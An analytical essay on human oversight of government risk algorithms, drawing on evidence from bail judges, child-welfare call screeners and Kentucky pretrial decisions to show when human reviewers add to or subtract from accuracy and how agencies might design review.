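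Misconduct means missing court or being arrested again before the case ends, and each rate covers only the people released. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is stricter has a difference of zero. The difference is positive if she chooses whom to release less well than the algorithm does, and negative if she chooses better.

The data cover 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city from 2016 to 2020. The city's algorithm used facts such as age and prior arrests. Judges overrode it in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% of cases where it recommended detention. Judges also had a written report with facts the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charges and a pretrial officer's concerns. They usually decided from this report, before a video hearing of less than five minutes.

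Angelova and colleagues used the city's nearly random assignment of judges to estimate how many detained defendants would have committed misconduct. For each risk cut-off, they looked at defendants at or below it and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100%, where no outcomes would be missing. Many judges released nearly everyone with a low score, so the extension was often short. Without this step, the researchers could have concluded only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

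Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges' decisions than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. The standard error is 6.1 points, so the share who did better could plausibly range from almost none to a little over 20%.

They also estimate that 69% of judges would have done better by releasing the same number of defendants at random, but this claim is less secure. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among released defendants and is estimated at 14.7% for all defendants. Since judges released 83%, these figures imply a rate of only about 9% among detained defendants, which would mean that judges detained safer people than they released. But the 14.7% estimate has a standard error of one point, almost as large as its 1.2-point difference from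 the rate among released defendants.

Money bail is one possible reason detained people might be safer. Defendants who could not pay counted as detained, so some may have stayed in jail because they were poor. Angelova and colleagues found that the less accurate judges set money bail more often and did worse among the people released on it.

The algorithm's advantage over random release was modest. Angelova and colleagues estimate that the misconduct rate would be 13.8% if judges released everyone the algorithm recommended releasing, and 14.7% if they released everybody. More than half of the 2.4-point difference therefore seems to come from judges' poor choices, and the rest from the algorithm's ability to identify risky defendants.

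These results are compatible with those of the Dane County trial. In Dane County, the PSA's recommendations were much harsher than the judge's decisions, which counted against the PSA in the comparison. Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness and compared only the choice of whom to release. The studies also involved different algorithms and courts, and the Dane County trial seems to have involved only one judge, who may have been unusually good.

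### What marked out the better judges

Unlike Green and Chen, Angelova and colleagues could check whether the people who beat the algorithm were just lucky. They split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. For every point by which a judge was predicted, based on the earlier half, to trail the algorithm, the judge trailed it by 0.69 points in the later half, so the differences between judges were at least partly real.

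They then labeled judges "low-skill" if they had at least a 90% probability of doing worse than the algorithm, and "high-skill" otherwise. Even a judge with an 80% probability of doing worse would therefore count as high-skill.

Seven of the eight characteristics tested did not significantly predict which group a judge was in: years of experience, sex, race, political affiliation, a law degree, a past career as a prosecutor, and how often the judge overrode the algorithm. The eighth was previous work in law enforcement. Former police officers were 24.6 percentage points less likely to be in the high-skill group. That result may be due to chance, because it was close to the usual limit for significance and eight characteristics were tested.

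High-skill and low-skill judges differed most clearly in how they used private information. Both groups overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants with similar records. Angelova and colleagues built a model to predict each group's release decisions from the recorded facts alone. The high-skill judges did better than the model of their own decisions, which suggests that they used relevant information that was not in the record. The low-skill judges did worse than the model of theirs, so the other influences on their decisions seem to have added mostly noise. They would have been more accurate if they had applied their usual approach to the recorded facts alone.

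Low-skill judges gave too much weight to things like an out-of-state address and too little to the warning signs noted by pretrial officers. After a hearing for someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other defendants with low scores, although this did not reduce misconduct. In a survey, they ranked demographic factors such as race as far more important than the high-skill judges did. The high-skill judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. Angelova and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, and a survey cannot show that considering those facts caused the high-skill judges' better results.

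The judges may also have had goals other than preventing misconduct, although the law allowed bail judges in the city to consider only the risk of misconduct. The results were similar when Angelova and colleagues counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes, and when they weighted each offence by its cost to society. The more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial differences in release among defendants with the same misconduct potential, so low-skill judges were not sacrificing accuracy for racial equality.

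Political pressure can still affect how judges use the advice. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing competitive partisan elections became much more likely, just before the vote, to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates changed little.

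### How much advice changes decisions in Kentucky

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that algorithms have had "at most modest effects" on real pretrial and sentencing decisions. The Dane County result fits this, but recommendations had a large effect on some cases in Kentucky.

*Algorithmic Help* (2023), a Plausibly Exogenous newsletter summarizing research by the economist Alex Albright, reports that Kentucky judges already saw risk scores before June 2011. From that month, they also received a recommendation, but only when the score was below a cut-off. Researchers can therefore study the effect of a recommendation separately from that of a score. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* found that recommendations for leniency increased lenient bail decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases.

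An effect of that size in marginal cases can still be small for the court as a whole. Suppose marginal cases are a tenth of the total and judges are lenient in half of them. A 35% increase would raise the lenient share of marginal cases from 50% to 67.5%, but the share of all defendants who receive lenient bail would rise by less than two percentage points. A lenient bail decision also does not guarantee release.

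Albright suggests that recommendations make mistakes less damaging to judges, who can put part of the blame on the algorithm if a released defendant commits a crime. If so, judges may follow a recommendation even when they learn nothing about the defendant from it, and a higher rate of agreement would not show that they have become better at forecasting.

Judges also differ in how they respond. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) cites an earlier paper by Albright on why the racial gap in incarceration grew after Kentucky introduced the tool. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more often, and judges overrode low and moderate risk ratings more often for Black defendants than for White ones. A small average change in release can therefore hide larger changes for particular groups.

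### Call workers and a faulty score

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016 the workers have seen a score from 1 to 20, based on the estimated chances that a child will be placed outside the home or be the subject of another report. If the placement score is 18 or more, the system flags the call for investigation, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

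The county later discovered that a technical fault had made some scores wrong, mainly because the system had entered zeros in place of real information about a family. Researchers could calculate what each score should have been and see how workers had responded to the wrong one. It would have been unethical to set up this test deliberately with real children.

Workers used the tool. Among calls that deserved a flag according to the corrected scores, the share investigated rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterward. But workers did not follow it automatically. They investigated 66% of all flagged calls and only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

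Workers seem to have been better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with displayed scores from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the rest. The social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the investigated cases with scores that were too low and in 15% of the others.

However, the fault did not affect calls at random, so families whose scores were too low might have differed in other ways from families with correct scores. In a follow-up, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova compared calls with similar corrected scores and allegations. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. Among investigated calls, the odds of services or a reopened case were about 2.8 times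 as high when the displayed score had been too low. The workers were therefore responding to real signs of risk, some of which even the corrected score would have missed.

The evidence on mistaken flags is much weaker. The follow-up included only 41 such calls, and workers seemed more likely to investigate them than similar calls without a flag. With so few calls, 57% has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the difference between 57% and 66% in the first study could easily be due to chance. Fogliato and colleagues see signs that workers had a slight tendency to follow flags too readily, perhaps because they needed a supervisor's approval to reject them.

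Selective labels also limit these results. Services and reopened cases show whether an investigation was worthwhile, but nothing similar exists for calls that workers decided not to investigate. The studies do not compare the workers' overall accuracy with the tool's, so they cannot show which was more accurate. Workers could have corrected many faulty scores and still been less accurate than the tool because they departed from correct ones.

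### Disparities among families

Fogliato and colleagues also compared the workers' decisions with a simulation in which the same share of calls was investigated, starting with the highest displayed scores. Poorer neighbourhoods are those where at least 20% of households are below the poverty line.

| Share of calls investigated | Workers before the tool | Workers with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
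| At least one Black child | 68% | 62% | 66% |
| No Black child | 59% | 53% | 51% |
| Difference | 9 points | 9 points | 15 points |
| Poorer neighbourhood | 66% | 58% | 65% |
| Other neighbourhood | 61% | 57% | 54% |
| Difference | 5 points | 1 point | 11 points |

The racial difference was the same before and after the county introduced the tool. It was smaller than it would have been under the tool alone because workers also relied on facts other than the score, such as the allegations, not because they treated scores for Black and other children differently. At the same score, a call involving a Black child had about 1.5 times the odds of an investigation in both periods.

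Whether a smaller difference is fairer depends on how many children in each group were in danger, which the records do not show. The tool's figures also come from the displayed scores, including the faulty ones, so a correctly working version might produce larger or smaller differences.

### Why the call workers did better than online participants

The call workers could hear the caller and search the county's records, while online participants saw little that the algorithm had not already used. The extra information probably helped, but it is not enough on its own, since the bail judges also had facts that the algorithm lacked and most of them still did worse than it did. As in the online experiments, departures from the algorithm that reflected little real information made their decisions less accurate.

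Experience may have helped too. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that the call workers had learned to assess families before the tool arrived, and wonder whether new staff would do as well. But years of experience did not predict which bail judges did better. Judges may learn less from experience because they never see what the people they detain would have done.

The kind of error is a better explanation. Many of the faulty scores came from missing information that workers could find in the county's database. A worker who knows a family has a long history with the agency can tell that a low score is suspicious, even if she could not estimate the family's risk more accurately than a tool that was working properly. Green and Chen's participants had no such faults to find, so to beat the algorithm they would have had to identify cases where a forecast based on correct information was still too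 high or too low.

The call-worker studies are therefore good evidence that officials can notice when a tool has the wrong facts, which matters for oversight, but they provide much less evidence about whether officials can improve a forecast based on correct facts. Researchers could test the two abilities separately by giving experienced staff closed cases, some with deliberately corrupted scores and others with correct scores plus notes the algorithm had not used.

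## What a shortfall or a tie implies about human oversight

People who see an algorithm's forecast often score below the algorithm, and sometimes they tie with it. A shortfall is not enough to show that the government should stop letting officials overrule the algorithm, and a tie is not enough to show that their oversight is working, because both conclusions need premises that an average score cannot establish.

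### The argument for removing the person

Governments have limited officials' discretion before. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) mention workers' compensation tables, which fix the payment for each injury, and mandatory sentencing laws, which legislators passed partly to prevent bias among judges. They knew of no law that bans people from taking part in an algorithmic decision, but the legal scholar Orly Lobel has proposed such a ban for cases where human involvement would "risk error and bias". Liability law could have a similar effect. If following a highly accurate system becomes the normal standard of medical care, a doctor who departs from it may have to pay for any harm that results.

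The full argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Assisted people score worse than the algorithm alone.
2. The score captures what matters in the decision.
3. The test resembles real use, including the algorithm's rare failures.
4. The person adds nothing else of value.
5. Officials should therefore have to follow the algorithm, or leave the decision to it.

The argument is strongest for bail. Angelova and colleagues estimated that the misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher under judges' decisions than it would have been under an algorithm that released equally many people. That is 24 more people who miss court or are arrested again for every 1,000 released. These judges had information that the algorithm lacked, and they were legally required to consider only the risk of misconduct. Inconsistency between judges is also unfair to defendants, since someone may stay in jail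 because of which judge heard the case.

If a judge objects that some cases are different, but a count of such judgements shows that he is still less accurate than the table, "we would be well advised to ignore him", Meehl wrote in a passage that Recht quotes. Meehl still wanted to keep clinicians, and he thought them indispensable for open-ended questions.

The evidence that assisted people score worse than the algorithm is strong for online participants and fairly strong for the judges in that city. In Dane County, however, the PSA alone was not reliably better than the judge. About one in ten of the judges Angelova and colleagues studied seemed to do better than the algorithm, and a rule binding every judge to the algorithm would lose what those judges add. A government would need evidence about its own officials and its own algorithm before it could use the argument.

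### Whether the score captures what matters

Forecasting whether someone will default is a different task from deciding whether to lend to them, and a Brier score measures only the forecast. A government loan programme also aims to help people whom banks turn away, and a judge has to consider a defendant's liberty as well as the risk of a missed court date.

In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people balance these goals. Their analysis covers 2,140 online workers. About half handled pretrial cases, and the rest handled applications for government home-improvement loans. In each group, only some workers saw the algorithm's forecast. A quarter of all the workers predicted each person's risk, and the others decided whether to detain the defendant or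 reject the loan.

Green and Chen had different people predict risk and make decisions, because asking the decision-makers for a risk estimate would itself have drawn their attention to risk. They used the average prediction for each defendant or applicant to estimate the risk that the decision-makers perceived.

| | Pretrial, no forecast | Pretrial, with forecast | Loans, no forecast | Loans, with forecast |
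|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average Brier reward of predictions | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Average predicted risk | 40.6% | 38.9% | 38.5% | 24.3% |
| Share detained or rejected | 44.5% | 42.1% | 22.1% | 23.1% |

In the loan task, participants who saw the forecast predicted risk much better and put the average applicant's risk 14 points lower than those who didn't, yet they rejected just as many applications. At the same perceived risk, the odds of rejection were 2.09 times as high with the forecast. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30%, the chance of rejection was 8.7% without the forecast and 18.8% with it.

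In the pretrial cases, perceived risk had a stronger effect on detention decisions among participants who saw the forecast. Each ten-point increase in perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 2.39 with the forecast, compared with 1.82 without it. Participants who saw the forecast were less likely than the others to detain defendants they considered low-risk, and more likely to detain those they considered high-risk.

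Green and Chen then simulated what would have happened if the forecast had improved people's predictions without changing how they weighed risk. Loan rejections would have fallen from about 22% to 15%, but with the changed weighting they rose to 23%. In pretrial cases, the changed weighting reduced detention for both Black and White defendants, but more for White defendants, so the racial difference in detention rates grew from 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points. Participants do not seem to have noticed that they were weighing risk differently, since those who saw the forecast expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who did not.

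A simpler explanation for some of the pretrial result may be that seeing the same forecast brings people's risk estimates closer together. Suppose everyone detains any defendant whose risk they put above 50%. If their estimates for one defendant average 60%, with a standard deviation of 20 points, about 69% of them will detain him. If the forecast reduces the standard deviation to ten points, 84% will. For a defendant with an average estimate of 40%, the share falls from 31% to 16%. Decisions then follow the average estimate more closely, even though nobody has changed how much weight they give to risk.

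That explanation does not fit the loans, where rejection became more likely at nearly every level of perceived risk. But participants may have been rejecting the riskiest-looking quarter or so of applicants, whatever risk they estimated for them. In that case, the forecast corrected their estimates without changing their decisions. Either way, a large improvement in forecasting did not lead to more loans.

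All these participants were laypeople doing a short online task. Green and Chen also describe an experiment in which 340 judges made simulated sentencing decisions. Seeing a risk assessment made judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a well-off one. The experiment did not measure the judges' own estimates of risk, so it can't show whether the assessment changed those estimates or led judges to give risk more weight.

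These results weaken the argument that officials should be bound by an algorithm because it forecasts better. They also pose a problem for defenders of discretion, who expect officials to supply the values that the algorithm leaves out, because people who saw a risk score may have given those values less weight.

A supporter of binding rules could reply that lawmakers should set the balance in the rule itself. If they decide how many needless detentions are as bad as one missed court date, that ratio determines the risk threshold for detention. This works best where the law names a single goal, as it did for the bail judges, and is harder where goals conflict in ways that lawmakers cannot foresee. Mandatory sentencing laws in the United States fixed the consequences of particular facts in advance, and courts later restored much of the judges' discretion.

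### Rare failures and a break-even point

A test can also leave out the cases where a reviewer would be most useful. Suppose a reviewer's uninformed deviations add 0.02 to the Brier loss per case, about the same as the gap in Green and Chen's first experiment. Suppose also that the algorithm occasionally forecasts a risk of 0.1 when the true risk is 0.9, perhaps because a clerk has attached the wrong record. A reviewer who notices and changes the forecast to 0.9 lowers the expected loss by 0.8², or 0.64.

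0.64 / 0.02 = 32

Catching one failure makes up for uninformed deviations in 32 cases, so review improves the average score if the reviewer catches a failure in more than about one case in 32.

The break-even point depends on how good the reviewer is:

| What the reviewer does | How common failures must be |
|---|---|
| Catches every failure and changes 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 in 32 |
| Catches every failure but changes 0.1 only to 0.5 | 1 in 24 |
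| Catches every failure, but also changes a correct 0.1 to 0.9 in 2% of cases | about 1 in 20 |
| Catches half the failures and changes 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 in 16 |

One in 32 is a high failure rate for a tool that is working properly, though a technical fault could push the rate higher for a while. If only one case in 1,000 is a failure, catching every failure lowers the average loss by 0.00064. For review to improve accuracy overall, the reviewer's other changes must add less than that to the average loss, so they can typically deviate from the forecast by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Very rare failures are therefore a reason to let officials override a forecast when they see that something has gone wrong, but on accuracy alone they do not justify letting officials adjust every forecast as they see fit.

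This calculation uses Brier loss, which gives equal weight to errors of the same size. If an undetected failure could lead to a child's death, and the usual deviations have only minor consequences, review could be worthwhile at a much lower failure rate.

A small test may contain no failures. With a failure rate of one in 32, a sample of 25 cases has a 45% chance of containing none, and a sample of 40 has a 28% chance. Researchers would need about 95 cases to have a 95% chance of including at least one. With a rate of one in 1,000, a sample of 300 cases has a 74% chance of containing none. Adding participants does not help if they all judge the same cases.

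How researchers choose cases can matter more than how many they choose. Green and Chen's second 2019 experiment used 300 defendants, enough to include about nine failures at a rate of one in 32. But the sample left out people with unusual records, and participants had no file to check, so they could not have discovered that a record belonged to someone else. The experiment measured the harm done by deviating from the algorithm when it works, but provided almost no evidence of how much human review helps when it fails.

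Recht notes that medical risk scores may stay unchanged for decades even though they become ineffective within years, while technology companies constantly retrain their models to keep them accurate. A trial in a tool's first year would miss this decline, and a reviewer may miss it too. Recht points out that if new cases are completely unlike past ones, the clinician's experience is no better a guide than the table.

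Failures that affect many cases are also the easiest for an agency to find by comparing forecasts with outcomes, without a person checking each case. Case-level review is more useful when an error affects one person, such as a mistaken identity, and someone with access to the file could spot it. The call workers who resisted erroneous scores show that experienced staff can sometimes catch errors, but their example doesn't establish how often failures occur or what share staff would catch elsewhere.

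### What a tie shows

A tie does not by itself show that human oversight works, even if officials have kept control without losing accuracy. A person who copies every forecast will also tie with the algorithm, but will catch none of its failures.

The table compares the expected results of four reviewers on 330 hypothetical cases. The algorithm's forecast is sound in 320 of them, and in the other ten it gives 0.1 when the true risk is 0.9. "Changes sound forecasts" means the reviewer makes uninformed changes to them, each of which worsens the expected result by 0.02.

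| Reviewer | Added loss on sound forecasts | Change in loss on failures | Gap per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes sound forecasts, catches no failures | 6.4 | 0 | 0.019 |
| Changes sound forecasts, catches all ten failures | 6.4 | −6.4 | 0 |
| Copies sound forecasts, catches all ten failures | 0 | −6.4 | −0.019 |

Two of these reviewers have the same average score as the algorithm. One changed none of its forecasts, while the other corrected serious errors in the forecasts for ten people and made the forecasts for 320 others slightly worse. Researchers can tell the two apart by reporting how often and how far each reviewer deviated from the algorithm, and how those deviations affected the score in different kinds of case.

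When people copy the algorithm's forecasts in a test where it never fails, their answers don't show whether they checked the files. A careful reviewer who checks each file and finds nothing wrong will give the same answers as someone who never opens one. To tell the two apart, a test must include cases in which the algorithm fails.

For recommendations that a person accepts or rejects, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a more formal way to distinguish the two kinds of tie. They look at cases where the person's own first answer differs from the algorithm's, and define reliance as the share of these in which the person adopts the algorithm's answer. They then compare four average scores:

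- B is the person's actual score.
- R₀ is the baseline, the better of two simple policies: always following the algorithm or always keeping one's own answer.
- R is the benchmark, the score of an ideal person who uses all the available information to choose between the two answers.
- Rₘ is the best possible score for someone who follows the algorithm exactly as often as the real person does.

The person's lost score then has two parts:

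reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss comes from following the algorithm too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. ("Discrimination" here means telling when the algorithm is more likely to be right, not ranking defendants by risk.)

Suppose a caseworker and an algorithm disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions. In 20 of these cases, the file shows that the algorithm's data are incomplete, and the caseworker's first answer is right in 15 of them. In the other 80, the algorithm is right 60 times. Always following the algorithm gives 65 right answers. The best policy, which is to override it only when data are missing, gives 75.

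| Caseworker | Times algorithm followed | Right answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the algorithm | 100 | 65 | 1 | 0 |
| Overrides ten cases with missing data and ten typical cases without | 80 | 65 | 0 | 1 |
| Overrides the 20 cases with missing data | 80 | 75 | 0 | 0 |

The first two caseworkers both tie with the algorithm. The one who always follows it needs a reason to look at the files. The one who overrides it in 20 cases is already overriding at the right rate, but needs help choosing which cases to override.

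Guo and colleagues' method also helps to explain why some researchers complain that people trust algorithms too little and others that people trust them too much. When assisted people score below the algorithm, they would have done better by following it more often. But many of their mistakes may still come from accepting bad recommendations. Judging each choice by whether the algorithm turned out to be right makes these findings look contradictory, because it assumes that people could have known the outcome in advance.

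For the same reason, the rate of agreement is a poor measure of oversight. Two European data-protection bodies have warned that if officials agree with an algorithm too often, regulators should treat the decisions as fully automated. Very high agreement may mean that nobody is checking, but good review of a reliable algorithm would also produce it. Officials who feel they must disagree now and then will make uninformed changes that reduce accuracy.

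### Green's critique of oversight policies

Green, the co-author of the experiments, takes the shortfall as evidence against a very common kind of law. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposed laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals. He sorted them by what they ask of people:

- 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. The best-known is the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).
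- 14 emphasise that officials must have discretion. They include Canada's directive on automated decisions and documents about COMPAS, the PSA and the Allegheny County tool.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". A Washington State law on facial recognition is one of them.

Green first claims that people cannot do what these policies ask. An agency may avoid a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve each result without looking at it. Officials with real discretion often override good advice and accept bad advice. In London, police officers using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. Training reduces people's tendency to defer to automated systems but does not eliminate it. Green also points out that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check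 its predictions.

This last point is persuasive, but less so for forecasts that use wrong facts. Someone who multiplies more slowly than a calculator can still notice that a colleague has typed in the wrong number. Green mentions the Allegheny County workers as an exception, but he makes little allowance for this kind of error in his general conclusion that people cannot provide reliable oversight.

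Some of Green's other evidence is also weaker than it looks. The 2019 finding that participants could not judge the algorithm's accuracy came from a test that almost nobody could have passed. He also cites judges who often overrode recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. This shows that the judges were stricter than the tools' designers, but does not by itself show that they detained the wrong defendants. Still, Green is right that lawmakers rarely had evidence that the oversight they required would work.

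Green's second claim is that oversight policies legitimise flawed tools, because officials and the public worry less about an algorithm when they believe someone is checking it. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court had concerns about the quality of COMPAS but allowed judges to use it in sentencing as long as they exercised discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green sees this as contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that is not allowed to change a sentence, and if it is allowed to, discretion does not resolve the court's concerns.

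Green slightly overstates the contradiction, since a score can matter in some cases without having mattered in this one. But the court also required a list of warnings about COMPAS, and a judge cannot determine from such a list how much weight a particular score deserves.

A wrongful arrest in Detroit shows how blame can shift to the officers who use an algorithm. Police arrested a Black man because of a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers should have investigated further, but they had not chosen to adopt such an error-prone system.

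Officials and companies in these cases used human oversight to defend an algorithm, but the cases do not show how often a government would have rejected the tool without that defence. *Loomis* provides the closest evidence, because the court made its approval depend on judges' discretion.

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to companies' misleading environmental claims. They note that some legal protections apply only to fully automated decisions, which gives organisations a reason to claim that a person is involved. They advise readers to ask what effect the person is supposed to have and whether anyone has shown it. Their inference from Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis that better models may lead to worse outcomes is less convincing. The meta-analysis found that people assisted by an algorithm that outperforms them do worse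 than the algorithm alone, but also that they gain more from its help than from a weaker algorithm's.

Green argues that if policymakers do not trust an algorithm without frequent overrides, they should improve it or stop using it. He would require agencies to justify each algorithm and test any proposed oversight before they adopt it. Lobel's argument from the same shortfall points towards removing the official, a conclusion Green does not draw. Which response is right in a given case depends partly on whether the algorithm would be acceptable on its own, and comparing it with assisted people cannot settle that.

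### Reasons, appeals and accountability

Many people want a human decision-maker for reasons other than accuracy. Crootof and colleagues list several roles for a person besides correcting errors, including justifying the decision, protecting the dignity of the person it affects and being accountable for it. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) argues that even when a judge or caseworker exercises sound judgement, it also matters whether the person they judge can understand, question and change the decision.

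If these goods are real, the person contributes something other than accuracy, and that might justify a small loss of accuracy. But an official who cannot spot the algorithm's errors may not be able to provide these goods either.

A judge's duty to give reasons concerns the decision, so meeting it does not require forecasting risk better than the algorithm. A judge who cannot tell whether a defendant's risk is 25% or 35% can still explain why neither figure justifies jail for a minor charge. The judge does need a real choice and an understanding of what the number means. If the judge adopts the recommendation and then looks for reasons to support it, the defendant receives an explanation that played no part in the decision. Even a sincere judge's reasons can mislead. Green and Chen's participants did not seem to know that the forecast had changed how they weighed risk, so they could not have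 told anyone about it.

Appeals depend even less on the reviewer's ability to find errors unaided. A father who learns that a child-welfare score left out his family's records can point this out, and an official then only has to check. This is the kind of private information that participants in the online experiments lacked. For appeals to work, people need to know that an algorithm was involved and what facts it used, and someone must have the power to change the result. Green objects that an appeal comes after the harm, and that many people lack the knowledge or means to make one. The delay is a serious limit in bail cases, where even a few days in jail can do damage.

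Some evidence also suggests that people value the chance to object more than the presence of an official. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites a study in which the ability to contest a decision made the process seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. The study measured perceptions, which can differ from how fair a process is. If the main aim is to let people object, an agency could have officials review only the contested cases. Officials would then adjust fewer forecasts, which could avoid much of the loss in accuracy.

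Accountability is the hardest of these goods to preserve when the reviewer cannot spot errors. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a tool that advises caseworkers on benefit claims. Officially, the caseworker has the final say, but a participant in the research pointed out that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify any departure from the tool's advice in writing to quality-control staff. If the caseworker misses an error by the tool, someone may lose benefits they are entitled to.

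The agency can then name the caseworker who made the decision, but the caseworker may have had no realistic chance of getting it right. Holding the caseworker responsible would not compensate the claimant or correct the tool. The managers who chose Avola and set the caseworker's deadlines had more control over the outcome, and they would be just as responsible for it if no caseworker reviewed the claim.

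## Designing and regulating human oversight

The managers who choose a risk tool also decide what its reviewers may change, what they see and how much time they get. The right choices depend on why assisted people do worse than the algorithm. Reviewers may be making changes without any information to justify them, or they may have useful facts but no good way to apply them. The tool may have rare faults that a reviewer could spot, or faults that nobody could detect from a single case. A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse.

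### When changes carry no information

If officials' changes to the algorithm's forecasts are unrelated to its errors, an agency can cap the size of those changes. With a cap of five percentage points, an uninformed change adds at most 0.0025 to the Brier loss. But the cap also limits good corrections. If a clerk's mistake has produced a forecast of 0.1 for someone whose risk is 0.9, moving it to 0.15 removes only 0.0775 of the 0.64 in avoidable loss. An agency that uses a cap therefore needs a separate way for officials to report wrong facts.

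The agency can instead require a recorded reason for each change, or a supervisor's approval, as Allegheny County does when a worker wants to close a flagged call. The form for recording the reason should list the facts the algorithm has already used and ask the official to name one that is missing or wrong. "Twelve prior arrests" would then not count as a reason to raise a forecast that already reflects them.

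Little evidence supports such rules, and Green lists written justification and supervisor approval among the mechanisms researchers still need to evaluate. The Allegheny workers may have followed mistaken flags slightly too readily, and the approval rule is one possible cause. Any rule that makes overrides harder will discourage some good ones. Busy staff can also learn which phrases supervisors accept, so the agency should check whether the overrides justified by each reason improve the forecasts.

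### When officials know something the algorithm does not

Here the agency can ask the judge for the fact and use a formula to set how much it changes the forecast. A judge might tick a box if a defendant has just lost his home, before seeing the algorithm's forecast. People in Green and Chen's forecast-first condition likewise made their own forecasts before seeing the algorithm's. Suppose courts release 200 such defendants with a forecast of 0.3, and 90 of them (45%) miss court. The formula can then give the next such defendant a forecast of 0.45, which lowers the expected loss by nearly 0.15², or 0.0225.

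With only ten past cases, the observed rate would be too unreliable to use this way. Its sampling error would add about 0.025 to the expected loss, more than the adjustment could reduce it. The agency should start with small adjustments and increase them as outcomes come in.

This procedure keeps the tally of hunches that Meehl demanded. It also avoids counting the same information twice, because the formula measures what the fact adds to the existing forecast. The evidence for the procedure is indirect. The better bail judges seemed to use relevant facts from outside the record, and radiologists did better with a clinical history that the algorithm lacked, but neither study tested a form like this one.

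Some facts are so rare that the agency will never collect enough cases to test them, so officials still need a way to act when such a fact really does make the formula's prediction wrong. Courts also see outcomes only for the people they release. A box marked "poor attitude" could bring prejudice into the formula, especially if the formula predicts arrest and police watch some groups more closely than others.

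### When failures are rare and recognisable

Software can check each record for likely errors, such as a zero where the county's files show a long history, or two birth dates for one person. The agency can then send those cases to someone who has time to read the file. It can do the same when the person affected disputes a fact.

The Allegheny workers who noticed scores that were too low are the best evidence that experienced staff can do this work. A series of workshops gives another reason not to make reviewers check everything. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked everything, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look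 for the system's typical mistakes or concentrate on borderline cases.

Borderline cases are a less promising target for human review in risk forecasting. When the threshold reflects the relative seriousness of false alarms and missed cases, flagging a case at the threshold and leaving it alone have the same expected loss, so the choice matters least on average for forecasts close to the threshold. Reviewing only borderline cases may also miss errors in the record, since a wrong record can produce a forecast far from the threshold, such as 0.1.

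Automatic checks find only the faults their designers thought of. The algorithm's own confidence may not be a reliable way to find the rest, since the language model in Xu and colleagues' study was about as confident when wrong as when right. The agency should therefore also review a random sample of unflagged cases. Even if a careful reviewer finds no fault in 200 of them, the fault rate among unflagged cases could be as high as 1.5%.

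### When reviewers cannot see the failure

An official who handles 20 defendants, each with a forecast of 0.2, expects four to miss court. If the true rate has risen to 0.26, the official will see about five, which gives no reason to suspect a problem. An agency with 400 such defendants expects 80 to miss court and will see about 104. That difference is three standard deviations, which is hard to explain by chance.

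This calls for system-level oversight, because adding more reviewers to individual cases would not help. The agency compares forecasts with outcomes at fixed intervals, for each level of risk and each group of people, and decides beforehand what result will make it refit or suspend the tool.

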